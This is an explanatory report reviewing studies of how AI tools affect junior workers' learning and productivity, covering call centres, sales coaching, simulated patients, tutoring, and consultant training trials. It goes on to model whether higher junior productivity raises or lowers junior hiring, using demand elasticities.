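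Headlines overstate how certain the result for juniors is. Only 24 of them completed the unaided review, and seven of those had worked without AI, according to a Korean forum post, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With groups of 17 and seven, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the trial detecting it. About a third of the lawyers dropped out. Google, which employs most of the researchers, paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

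### Surgeons and endoscopists

Surgical robots are an earlier example of machines changing how doctors learn. The organizational researcher Matthew Beane spent two years comparing robotic with traditional surgery in American teaching hospitals and published the results in 2019 as *Shadow Learning*. In a traditional operation, the surgeon needs an assistant, so a trainee helps from the start and gradually does more. With a surgical robot, one surgeon at a console can control all the instruments. Trainees had much less to do, and many finished their training without becoming competent with the robot.

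A minority of trainees did learn, mostly by going around the official system. They specialized in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and found chances to operate with little supervision. Beane called this shadow learning. There were not enough such chances for every trainee to learn this way.

The robots were not AI, and the surgeon controlled every movement. Beane also could not assign trainees to robots at random. His fieldwork is still the closest parallel to a law firm whose software reads the leases, because in both cases the senior can finish the job without the junior's help. The short experiments could not show this because they all gave the learner a task.

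A 2025 study of endoscopists in Poland looked at the loss of existing skill. These doctors began using software on some days to highlight possible precancerous growths, called adenomas, during colonoscopies. Scientific American reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived. Over the next three months, the rate on days without the software fell to 22.4%.

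These doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study shows experienced doctors losing a skill and gives no direct evidence about trainees. It was also observational, and something else that changed over those months, such as the mix of patients, could account for part of the fall. If the effect is real, it is also a problem for training, because juniors learn from seniors, who may be losing the skills they are supposed to teach. The senior patent lawyers, however, improved over a similar period, perhaps because drafting with AI made them evaluate its text, while the endoscopists could wait for the software to flag something.

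### From an hour to a career

People seem to keep learning when they attempt the work before asking for help, ask for hints or explanations, and check that they understand what the AI produces. They learn least when they hand over the part of the task that would have taught them something. Of these experiments, only the school trial randomly assigned people to anything close to these two ways of using AI. The rest of the evidence supports the same conclusion but comes mainly from people who chose their own approach.

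It is harder to judge whether lost hours of practice make a lawyer less capable after ten years. Small losses could accumulate, since someone who doesn't fix errors now will be less able to spot them later. Fan cites research on learning showing that practice that feels difficult often produces longer-lasting knowledge. Fan also describes a trial with 120 participants in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later, so at least some losses last beyond the study session.

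On the other hand, a programmer who must use Trio every day has reasons to learn it that a participant paid $150 for an online experiment doesn't have, because she will meet the same errors again and her colleagues will ask her to explain her code. A one-hour test also can't measure much of what a senior professional knows, such as when a client is about to make a mistake or which contract clause the other side will give up.

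The tools have also changed. Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, and they expect coding agents to harm learning more because people can get finished work from them without thinking of good questions. But if agents become reliable enough at debugging, employers may care less whether a junior can debug. The experiments don't measure which of the lost skills firms will still need.

The ways of using AI that teach people the most save the least time. The programmers who learned Trio well with AI took about as long as those who worked without it. A firm that wants its juniors to learn would have to let them work more slowly than they could with AI, which adds to the cost of training in Becker's equation.

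## Studies of AI used to train workers

A firm may be able to avoid this trade-off if juniors keep doing the work themselves and AI helps the people who teach them. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studies a large financial company in western Europe that did this in its call centre. Beginners' calls became 17% shorter and other agents' calls 7% shorter, although none of the agents used AI themselves. This study is the closest so far to a direct test of whether AI-assisted training makes junior workers more productive on the job.

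### Every call instead of three

Most customers call this company about their pensions, often because they are retiring, getting divorced or dealing with a death in the family. New agents take a four-week course before they answer calls. After that, they meet one-on-one with a trainer for 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. The trainers are former agents, and each works with a single team.

Trainers used to prepare for a session by picking three of the agent's recent calls and writing a report on them. Agents averaged almost 200 calls a month, so three calls could easily miss an occasional weakness. Trainers and agents told the researchers that the chosen calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about them.

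In 2023 the company gave its trainers software that analyses the transcript of every call. It labels the topic and measures how long the agent spoke, was silent or left the customer on hold. It also detects speech habits, such as how often an agent asks clarifying questions or interrupts, according to IAB-Forum, the online magazine of Germany's Institute for Employment Research. The software sorts calls into categories that the company chose in advance. It is not generative and writes no advice. Trainers saw the results on a dashboard and decided what to tell each agent.

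Trainers for two of the five teams got the data in May 2023, and trainers for two more got it in July. The fifth team's trainers got it in November, after the study had ended. The software had scored everyone's calls from the start, so Fouarge and colleagues could compare the teams before and after each date, using records of 187,839 calls by 147 agents. The new feedback cut the average call from 636 seconds by 61 seconds, or about 10%. That is similar to the time customer-support workers saved on each chat when AI suggested their replies.

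### What beginners and other agents improved

| Part of the call | Agents with 0–4 months' experience | Agents with 5 months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Whole call | 777 seconds, down 131 (17%) | 555 seconds, down 41 (7%) |
| Speaking | 430 seconds, down 66 (15%) | 335 seconds, down 29 (9%) |
| Customer on hold | 266 seconds, down 52 (19%) | 161 seconds, down 8 (5%, could be chance) |
| Silence | 81 seconds, down 14 (17%) | 59 seconds, down 3 (6%, could be chance) |

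When beginners didn't know an answer, they put the customer on hold while they searched the company's systems or asked a colleague. This took up about a third of their average call. With the new data, a trainer could sort a beginner's calls by topic and notice, for example, that the beginner kept putting customers on hold when they asked about divorce. Together they could work out what the beginner didn't understand and plan how to fix it.

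This matters most for rare topics. Calls about unemployment last 15 minutes on average but make up only 1% of the total, so a new agent might get two a month. That gives her little chance to learn from practice, and a trainer who picks three of her calls to review probably won't hear one about unemployment.

To check this explanation, the researchers identified the two topics on which each agent's calls had been longest before the change. Beginners' calls became 149 seconds shorter on those topics and 63 seconds shorter on others, though the 63-second drop could be due to chance. Calls on an agent's slowest topics would probably get shorter later by luck alone, but this was equally true for the comparison group.

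Agents with at least five months' experience saved time mainly by talking less. The share of their calls containing filler words like "um" fell by about 4 percentage points, as did the share containing hedges like "maybe" and "I think". These changes, along with changes in the use of abbreviations such as "info", explain more than half of the fall in their speaking time. Beginners' speech seems to have improved by a similar amount, but there were too few of them to be sure.

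Five months is not long, and most of the "long-tenured" agents who got the new feedback had been there for less than a year. The company's most experienced agents had a separate training programme and never received the AI feedback. The study therefore compares beginners with slightly more experienced agents, and it can't show whether AI feedback would help much more experienced ones.

In Becker's equation, better feedback raises a trainee's output, and it may also lower the cost of training her, because she interrupts her colleagues less. The agents took every call without AI, so their improvement is a gain in unassisted performance. Researchers in the customer-support study could observe unassisted performance only during outages. However, the agents were still meeting their trainers every couple of weeks, so we don't know how much of the improvement they would have retained if the sessions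 had stopped.

### Shorter calls but no more of them

Agents took about 22 calls a day before the change, and the average afterwards was not detectably different. Agents only answer incoming calls, so customers determine the number. Calls rose only at the upper end of the distribution, by five or six a day, probably because more customers were waiting.

Saving 61 seconds on each of 22 calls a day adds up to about 22 minutes. Beginners took slightly more calls and saved more time on each, for a total of over 50 minutes a day. Agents also answer emails and do paperwork, so they may have used the extra time for that. But a company with a fixed number of calls could equally use the time saved to employ fewer agents.

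The shorter calls don't seem to have annoyed customers. Customers' satisfaction ratings for beginners rose by about half a point from an average of 8, while ratings for other agents showed no clear change. Customers rated only about 7% of calls, though, and the company doesn't record how well each problem was solved.

### How far to trust five teams

The company introduced the software one team at a time, and each team had its own trainer. If a trainer happened to get better at the job that summer, the estimated effect of the software would include any resulting gains. Fouarge and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if the agents were independent of one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

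The fifth team was also an odd comparison group, because 72% of its agents were the veterans with separate training. The researchers adjusted for experience and got similar results when they left the veterans out. The results also barely changed when they compared the first two teams with the two teams in a distant location that were still waiting for the July rollout. These checks make a fluke less likely, but the study still covers only five teams.

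Call centres are also unusually well suited to this method, because agents have hundreds of similar conversations, the company records them all, and a long call is usually a sign of trouble. Fouarge and colleagues expect that the method could work in other places with plenty of data, such as factories and hospitals. It would probably work less well for junior lawyers, who produce far fewer documents and whose time spent on a contract is a poor measure of its quality.

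### AI sales coaches

Giving the AI's feedback to a trainer first may have been important. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) found that the workers who most needed to improve gained little when the feedback came directly from the software. The experiments were conducted at two financial technology companies before ChatGPT existed and used software that analysed agents' conversations with customers.

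In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 429 sales agents to an AI coach or a human one. The AI coach's advantage over human coaching was largest for middle-ranked agents and small for those at the bottom or the top. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020), a summary of the same research, explains that the weakest agents couldn't absorb so much feedback, while the strongest didn't like taking it from a machine.

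In a second experiment with 100 bottom-ranked agents, the researchers fixed the first problem by limiting how much feedback the AI coach gave, and sales performance improved substantially. In a third, they assigned 451 bottom- and top-ranked agents to an AI coach, a human manager, or a manager who passed on the AI's feedback. Both bottom- and top-ranked agents sold more with the combination than with either coach alone, and the bottom-ranked agents gained more.

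The combination helped because software can review far more conversations than a manager has time for, while a manager can judge how much criticism a worker can take and how to phrase it. The European call centre divided the work in much the same way. AI therefore makes the manager's part of the training more effective, but the firm still has to pay for the manager's time.

These experiments had the advantage of measuring real sales, but they ranked agents by performance rather than experience, so a bottom-ranked agent may have been in the job for years. Today's chatbots can adjust the amount and tone of their feedback in ways the older software couldn't, so weaker workers might now learn more easily from an AI coach.

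### Practising on simulated patients

Software can also play the customer so that trainees can practise. Most recent trials of this come from health care, where trainees have long practised with actors, who are expensive. None of the trials below measured how trainees did with real patients.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) recruited 94 novice counsellors for a single 75-minute session. Everyone practised by text for 20 minutes with a patient played by GPT-4o, and a randomly chosen group also got AI feedback on each of their replies. The researchers compared how the counsellors handled other simulated patients before and after the practice.

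Counsellors who got feedback became better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had told them. Those who only practised did not, and their empathy fell by about half a standard deviation. The difference between the groups in empathy was 0.72 standard deviations. Louie and colleagues think the simulated patients' behaviour explains these results. The patients responded sceptically to suggestions, so counsellors in both groups made fewer bad ones. But the patients reacted in much the same way whether or not the counsellor showed empathy, so counsellors without feedback had no reason to keep trying to show it.

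If that is right, a simulation can teach bad habits as easily as good ones, depending on what it rewards. But the researchers scored the conversations with AI classifiers that made a fair number of mistakes, and the study had no group that trained without AI.

*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more convincing test. The researchers asked 51 health-care students and clinicians to discuss advanced cancer with an actor over video, before and after 30 minutes of training. About half trained by talking to an animated patient with incurable lung cancer and getting automated feedback, and the rest read about the same skills. The actors scored each conversation, as did four other people who watched recordings without knowing who had trained with AI.

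On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.67 in the AI group and from 0.59 to 0.65 in the reading group. The AI group improved more but ended up only 0.02 ahead, because it had started lower. Some of its larger gain may be due to bad luck in the first conversation. The second conversation took place on the same day, so the scores don't measure whether the gains lasted, and reading is a weak baseline for judging any kind of practice.

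A longer trial was less encouraging. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Xining Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) used a coin toss to give 22 of 50 British medical students a simulated patient for three months on top of their usual classes. They asked these students to complete at least ten 20-minute sessions. In the next practical exam, the AI group's communication scores were about 11 points higher than the previous year, and the other group's were about 6 points higher. With so few students, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 22. The developers added automated scoring of students' consultations only in later versions of the simulator, which may matter given the results for the counsellors who practised without feedback.

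Trials comparing AI with human practice partners have had mixed results. Xining Wang and colleagues cite a trial with 56 students in which those who practised on an AI patient scored 87 in an exam, compared with 74 for those who used conventional role play. AI may compare less well with professional actors. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 378 medical students in which both methods improved students' ratings of their own skills, but actors improved them more.

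A simulator can be useful without matching an actor, because a junior can practise with it at any hour for almost nothing. But these trials can't show whether someone who has rehearsed 20 difficult conversations with software handles the next real one better, which is what an employer needs to know.

### Live advice for tutors

The largest recent trial measured real work. *Tutor CoPilot* (Rose Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that gives online maths tutors advice while they teach. The tutors worked by text chat with children aged roughly 8 to 12 who had fallen behind at school. When a child made a mistake, tutors could press a button to get three suggested replies, based on how experienced teachers explained their reasoning. They could edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore them all.

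The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors for seven weeks in the spring of 2024. Children had to pass a short test at the end of each lesson before moving on. They passed in 66% of lessons with tutors who had the tool and 62% with tutors who didn't. The tool raised the pass rate from 56% to 65% for the lowest-rated third of tutors, and from 61% to 68% for the least experienced third. That put both groups level with, or ahead of, the best-rated and most experienced tutors without the tool.

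Tutors with the tool asked children to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave empty praise less often. The company already taught both habits in its ordinary training, so the tool seems to have helped tutors use them at the right moment. The researchers estimate that the tool costs about $20 per tutor a year, and they cite a cost of at least $4,800 per teacher for a traditional coaching programme.

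The researchers detected no improvement in the children's end-of-year maths test scores, but this was a poor test of the tool because the children kept switching between tutors who had it and tutors who didn't. More important for junior workers, nobody took the tool away to see whether the tutors had improved. If a tutor still asked good questions without it, instead of going back to "good try", then $20 would have bought excellent training. Otherwise, the tool would only have helped while the tutor was using it. Rose Wang and her colleagues plan to study this next. A separate randomized trial at a large technology company, registered as *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, gives sales and support staff AI assistants that listen to their calls. Its planned outcomes include what the staff learn afterwards and whether they stay.

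## Trials of teaching workers to use AI

Teaching juniors to use AI differs from using AI to teach them their jobs. Most trials are poorly designed to measure the effect of teaching workers to use AI, because the workers who got a tool usually got lessons with it, as the customer-support workers and the patent lawyers did. To isolate the effect of the lessons, researchers have to give two groups the same tool and train only one, as an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did in 2023. Half an hour of instruction made consultants slightly better at a task that suited AI and possibly worse at one that didn't.

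### Half an hour of training at BCG

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 early-career consultants. Everyone first did a practice task alone. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training. Good work counted towards the consultants' bonuses. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results concern a model more than three years old.

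BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), describes the training, which took about 30 minutes. Consultants learned good practice for the kind of task they were about to do, saw an example, and tried GPT-4 on the practice task they had just finished.

About half of the consultants then planned a new shoe, from the first ideas to a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 was good at this. The others advised the head of a fictional company on which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong on a first attempt. These consultants had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interviews with the company's staff.

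| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: how well argued, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, access to GPT-4 raised quality by 30%, and training raised it by a further 3%. The gain from training is unlikely to be due to chance when measured by the original graders' marks, but it is less certain when measured by the marks shoe-design experts gave the same work. The training was tailored to the task, so a general course on AI might add even less.

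Consultants who had done badly on the practice task gained the most from AI. Candelon and colleagues report that they improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the top performers. Some of this difference may be due to luck, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared AI users' marks with their own earlier marks, and people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. We also can't learn from the experiment whether juniors gain more than seniors, since it included only juniors.

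### More training, more wrong answers

Without AI, 16% of the consultants who worked on the brand problem chose the wrong brand. With GPT-4, 29% did, and with GPT-4 and training, 40% did. The harm from using AI is clear, but the extra harm from the training is less certain, since a gap that large would appear 8 to 10% of the time even if the training made no difference.

The result is still surprising because, according to Candelon and colleagues, the trainers showed this group an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and told them not to rely on it heavily for such problems. The researchers suggest that training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool, but they didn't test this. Trained consultants spent almost five minutes less on the problem than untrained ones with the same tool, which fits this explanation, but people who have learned to write better prompts might also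 finish sooner.

Consultants who were given ChatGPT for data-science tasks in the experiment also showed signs of overconfidence. Afterwards, they overestimated what ChatGPT could do by more than the consultants without it did. But everyone who had ChatGPT had also been trained, so we can't tell whether the tool or the training made them overconfident.

Using AI also made mistakes on the brand problem harder to notice. Graders who didn't know the right answer marked each recommendation out of 10 for how clear and well supported it was. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it. If a junior hands in a persuasive memo with the wrong conclusion, her manager may have to redo the analysis to find the error, which adds to the cost of supervising her.

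On the shoe task, people who changed GPT-4's draft more tended to get lower marks, so copying was a good strategy, but on the brand problem, copying led people to wrong answers. Consultants therefore had to recognize which kind of task they were facing, and the half-hour of training doesn't seem to have taught them how.

Experience may help with this. Averaged over all three groups, consultants in their first year at BCG were 12 percentage points less likely than the others to choose the right brand, but they did no worse on the shoe task. All the consultants were junior, so even a year or two of experience seems to have mattered.

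The brand problem is only one task, and a 2026 model might well solve it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new release can make AI capable of a task it used to fail. This makes it hard to teach people what AI can't do, because a lesson about GPT-4's weaknesses in 2023 would mislead someone using a current model. A consultant's knowledge of why a brand is losing money goes out of date more slowly.

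### Two kinds of training at Gap

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of teaching people to use AI. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, ran their experiment at a training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Everyone had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Everyone also got some instruction, so the trial can't show whether training is better than no training.

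In the first exercise, pairs of employees each wrote a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half of the 194 pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through, and then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. They had 30 minutes.

Pairs told to use the prescribed method did worse than pairs who worked freely. Only 71 of the 97 handed in a plan, compared with 93 of the 97 who worked freely. Their plans averaged 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the other group. Many pairs never managed to connect, and others connected but then used Copilot separately. Even the 22 pairs who reported following the whole procedure averaged only 12.5. Farach and colleagues suggest that the procedure took up time the pairs could have spent on the plan, and that Copilot lacked enough information about their departments to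 write a good draft.

In the second exercise, each person worked alone on a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. Those who had worked freely in the first exercise got a standard lesson on Copilot's features and basic prompting. The others learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", like a smart intern who needs context and feedback, and practised improving its answers over several rounds.

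People who had the thought-partner lesson averaged 18.1 out of 20, and the others averaged 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI model graded the responses and gave 68% of them full marks, which left little room to detect an improvement. After seeing how many responses had received full marks, the researchers chose to compare the share of perfect scores instead, which was 77% in the thought-partner group and 62% in the other group.

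Dropouts are a bigger problem. Only 87 of the 194 people assigned to the thought-partner lesson handed in a response, compared with 123 of the 194 assigned to the standard one. If we count everybody assigned to each lesson, 35% of the thought-partner group and 39% of the standard group produced a perfect response, so the advantage disappears. The lesson may not have caused the dropouts, because the same people had just struggled through the prescribed procedure and some may have been tired or fed up.

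The standard group attended in the morning and the thought-partner group in the afternoon, so any difference between the sessions could have affected the results. Farach and colleagues calculate that afternoon tiredness would have to be about three times as harmful as past research suggests to explain the poor results of the pair exercise, but they can't rule out other problems with the afternoon session, such as a slower network.

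The AI grader also favoured long documents. Adjusting for length reduces the gap between the two groups of pairs by about a third, but a clear difference remains. Human graders were much stricter, giving a sample of responses to the individual exercise an average score of 11.8, although they often disagreed with one another.

The evidence against the rigid procedure is therefore fairly good, at least for a short task with unreliable video calls, but the evidence for the thought-partner lesson is weak. Neither result is specifically about juniors, because the participants ranged from staff with no management role to directors. The effects didn't differ detectably between people with more and less experience of AI.

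### Skill in using AI

Training people to use AI would matter more if skilled users gained much more from it than everyone else. Bharat Anand and Lihi Idan tested this in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, the experiment in which skill with AI, but not grades, predicted who gained from it. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, as stand-ins for early-career workers. The students had three days to learn how large language models work and had to study at least three hours a day. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except AI.

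Students with ChatGPT scored 56% on the final exam, and the others scored 48%. Twenty students without AI dropped out, compared with nine who had it, so the two groups that took the exam may not have been entirely comparable.

Anand and Idan call skill in prompting the model and checking its answers "AI interaction competence". Students who knew little about the subject gained the most from ChatGPT if they had this skill, but much less if they lacked it. Differences in this skill could explain why some trials find large gains for beginners and others find none.

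The paper is unclear about how it measured this skill. It lists the skill among the things students rated in themselves before the experiment, but elsewhere it says that students did not rate themselves and that the measure came from their behaviour. The researchers also didn't assign the skill at random. Students who are good at questioning a chatbot may simply be better at noticing what they don't understand, and a lesson on prompting wouldn't necessarily teach others to do that.

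The paper recommends training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes to teach the skill but didn't test them. It tested other kinds of help for students who had ChatGPT but knew little about the subject. Those given a map of the main topics, with a suggested order for studying them, scored 45%, and their scores varied less than those of similar students without the map, who scored 38%. Students who had to study for an extra hour a day scored 37%, so more time with the tool didn't help.

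The gain from the map could be due to chance, because the groups were small. It seems larger for students who were less skilled with AI, though this result is equally uncertain. If it is real, a beginner who doesn't know what to ask may need an outline of the subject more than a course on prompting. A senior lawyer could write such an outline for a new associate in an afternoon, listing the clauses that matter in a lease and the order in which to check them.

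### Showing firms where AI fits

People can know how to use AI and still not see where it would be useful. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested whether firms do better when they learn where others have found a use for AI. The study covered 515 fast-growing startups over a ten-week programme.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a trial in which all of the startups got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business topics. The trial therefore measures the effect of the case studies on startups that already had AI tools and technical training.

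The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others did, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup probably gained much less than the average.

This is the largest benefit from training in any of these trials, but it came from teaching people who could change how a whole company works. One startup, for example, built a system that sorted incoming work, checked it against the rules and set prices for bids. The company went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme without hiring any technical staff. A first-year associate may notice that AI could handle half the steps in a contract review, but she can't change what the firm does with the other half or how it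 bills the client, so this kind of lesson may be worth more to the partners than to her.

The startups that studied the cases wanted no more workers than the others, despite growing faster, and they sought 39.5% less outside investment. Startups employ few people and don't train juniors the way a law firm does, so their hiring plans are a poor guide to those of large employers. Still, the results show that training can make a firm much more productive without leading it to plan more jobs.

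### What a short course can teach

Workers can learn a tool's features and basic prompting in half an hour, and at BCG this was enough to improve their work on tasks that AI already did well. The lesson costs so little that a firm needn't worry about losing its investment if a worker leaves. But senior employees, a rival's new recruits and graduates still looking for a job can take the same lesson, so although an employer may prefer applicants who know how to use AI, the skill won't give any of them an advantage for long.

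Judging AI output seems to take longer to learn and to depend more on knowledge of the subject. The warning at BCG didn't stop consultants from accepting a wrong answer, and users of Claude Code who knew their field succeeded more often than those who didn't. None of the trials tested this directly by teaching some workers about the subject and others about AI, and comparing how many of the AI's mistakes each group caught.

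We also don't know how long the benefits of such training last. The BCG consultants did their task straight after the lesson, the Gap employees did theirs the same day, and the Texas students took their exam after three days of study. The startup programme lasted ten weeks. Farach and colleagues cite research on workplace training in general, in which brief courses often changed people's attitudes at first, but the change faded without further practice.

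The 400 hours that Ropes & Gray offers its new associates is 800 times as long as BCG's lesson, so these trials are weak evidence of what the firm will gain. The benefit may depend largely on how the associates spend the time. Those who build a tool for reviewing leases have to decide what it should look for and check whether it found everything, which would teach them something about leases as well as AI.

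## Whether higher junior productivity leads firms to hire more juniors

If training lets a first-year associate review thirteen leases a week instead of ten, each review costs her firm less. The firm can then charge less, win more work and hire more associates, but it also needs fewer associates for the leases it already has. Whether hiring rises or falls depends mainly on how much more work clients send when the price drops.

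### The hiring condition

Let a be the factor by which training multiplies a junior's output, here 1.3, and suppose her wage stays the same. The cost of each review then falls to 1/a of what it was. If the firm passes on the whole saving, and the elasticity of demand for junior work is ε, clients buy a^ε times as many reviews. Each junior does a times as many, so the number of juniors the firm needs changes by the factor:

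a^ε / a = a^(ε − 1)

If ε is 0.5, a 30% gain in output multiplies the number of juniors firms need by 1.30^(−0.5) ≈ 0.88, a fall of about 12%. If ε is 1.5, the factor is about 1.14, so firms need about 14% more juniors. If ε is 1, the number doesn't change.

For some junior work, the elasticity is probably close to zero. Better coaching shortened beginners' calls by 17% at the European call centre, but customers phoned because they were retiring or getting divorced, and quicker answers don't make either more common.

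A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its whole industry. If one law firm trains its associates unusually well, it can undercut its rivals and take some of their clients. It may then hire more juniors while the rivals hire fewer. So even good evidence that firms hire more juniors after adopting an AI tool wouldn't prove that junior hiring would rise across the profession.

The formula also rests on two assumptions that make training look more effective. One is that wages stay the same. Reading leases is a general skill, so rival firms may bid up the pay of anyone who does it faster. If the associate's wage also rises by 30%, each review costs as much as before, clients buy no more of them, and firms need 23% fewer juniors.

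The other assumption is that training is free. If it added 10% to the cost of employing a junior, firms would employ about 1% fewer juniors with ε at 1.5, instead of 14% more.

### Closing a 19% shortfall

Closing the 19% shortfall in the ADP payroll records would require a^(ε − 1) to equal 1/0.81, or about 1.23. The table shows that the result depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity ε | Juniors employed if output rises 30% | Gain in output that would close a 19% shortfall | Shortfall left after a 20% gain |
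|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% fewer | No gain would | 26% |
| 1 | No change | No gain would | 19% |
| 1.5 | 14% more | 52% | 11% |
| 2 | 30% more | 23% | 3% |

The 20% gain in the last column comes from the call centre, where an agent whose calls take 17% less time can handle about 20% more per hour (1/0.83 ≈ 1.20). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found similar gains from using AI tools, of 15 to 30% in most workplace experiments. If ε is 1.5, gains in that range would leave a shortfall of 8 to 13%.

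These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has shown that AI caused the whole 19%. Many juniors also already use AI tools, so the payroll records may include the effects of past gains, and adding those gains would count them twice.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Researchers can estimate ε by looking at how many juniors firms employ when juniors become cheaper for a reason other than higher productivity. A wage subsidy, for example, lowers the cost of each lease review, as higher productivity does, but each associate still reviews ten leases a week. The number of juniors employed should therefore rise by ε percent for each one percent fall in the cost of employing them.

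Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden cut the payroll tax that employers pay on young workers, which made it possible to measure how much more firms hire when young workers cost less. *Payroll taxes and youth labor demand* (Egebark and Kaunitz, 2018) estimates an elasticity of only 0.3, meaning that a 1% fall in the cost of young workers raises their employment by about 0.3%. At that elasticity, if each junior produced 30% more at the same wage, firms would employ 17% fewer juniors.

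The response varied with age and the state of the economy. In the working-paper version, *Payroll Taxes and Youth Labor Demand* (Egebark and Kaunitz, 2014), employment rose four to five times as much among workers aged 21 and 22 as among 25-year-olds. The estimated elasticity fell almost to zero in the 2009 recession.

Saez, Schoefer and Seim, in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, studied a Swedish payroll tax cut from 31% to 15% for workers aged 26 or under. The cut raised their employment rate by 2 to 3 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them left or lost their jobs, not because firms hired more. This weakens the case that cheaper junior work will revive hiring, and the recent American decline in junior employment has come from reduced hiring.

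Firms may respond more if they have longer to adjust. *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies*, by Seim, Saez and Schoefer, reports that the long-run effects on employment were twice as large as the medium-run ones, and that some persisted after the subsidy no longer applied. Doubling Egebark and Kaunitz's estimate would still leave it well below 1, though the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The tax cut also covered young people working in shops and restaurants, and demand for junior lawyers or programmers may respond quite differently.

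Estimates for workers in general are also low. *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand* (Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch, 2014) pooled the results of earlier studies. Its preferred estimate, as quoted in the blog post *Labor Demand Elasticity*, is 0.25, with a range from 0.07 to 0.45. This figure holds a firm's output constant, so it covers only how far firms switch between workers and other inputs such as machines. It probably understates ε because it leaves out the new customers whom lower prices attract.

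Demand may be more elastic in software. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* simulates what would have happened in the United States if firms could have hired no more foreign computer scientists in 2004 than in 1994. Computer scientists' wages would have been 2.8 to 3.8% higher, and their total employment 3.8 to 9.0% lower. Dividing the fall in employment by the rise in wages gives an elasticity between about 1 and 3. But the estimate partly reflects the model's assumptions, and it covers senior computer scientists as well as juniors.

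OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to estimate, for more than 900 occupations, how much more of each occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10%. Demand for the work of software developers and graphic designers was among the most elastic, on a chart that stops at 1.8. Even at an elasticity of 1.8, output per worker would have to rise by 30% to close a 19% shortfall. Many other occupations had much lower elasticities.

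Richmond calls the estimates rough indicators. For teachers, GPT-5.4 gave elasticities between 0.3 and 0.45, while research on Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found 0.72. Combining the elasticities with other scores, Richmond classifies 12% of American jobs as likely to grow with AI, 18% as at higher risk of automation, and 24% as being in occupations that will still need people, but perhaps fewer.

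None of these figures measures demand for junior professional work since AI became widely used. An elasticity above 1 is plausible for software, where cheaper code makes new projects affordable, but much less plausible for answering calls about pensions. For law, it could be above or below 1. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and can give clients more advice at a lower price, which may bring in more work. But she might instead have less to do, and her firm might need fewer lawyers.

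### When AI does the junior's tasks

The formula so far assumes that AI takes no work away from juniors. If software instead takes over 30% of the work clients used to pay juniors to do, the number of juniors is multiplied by 0.70 × a^(ε − 1). If training raises each junior's output by 30% and ε is 1.5, this equals 0.70 × 1.14 ≈ 0.80, so firms employ 20% fewer juniors even though the training worked.

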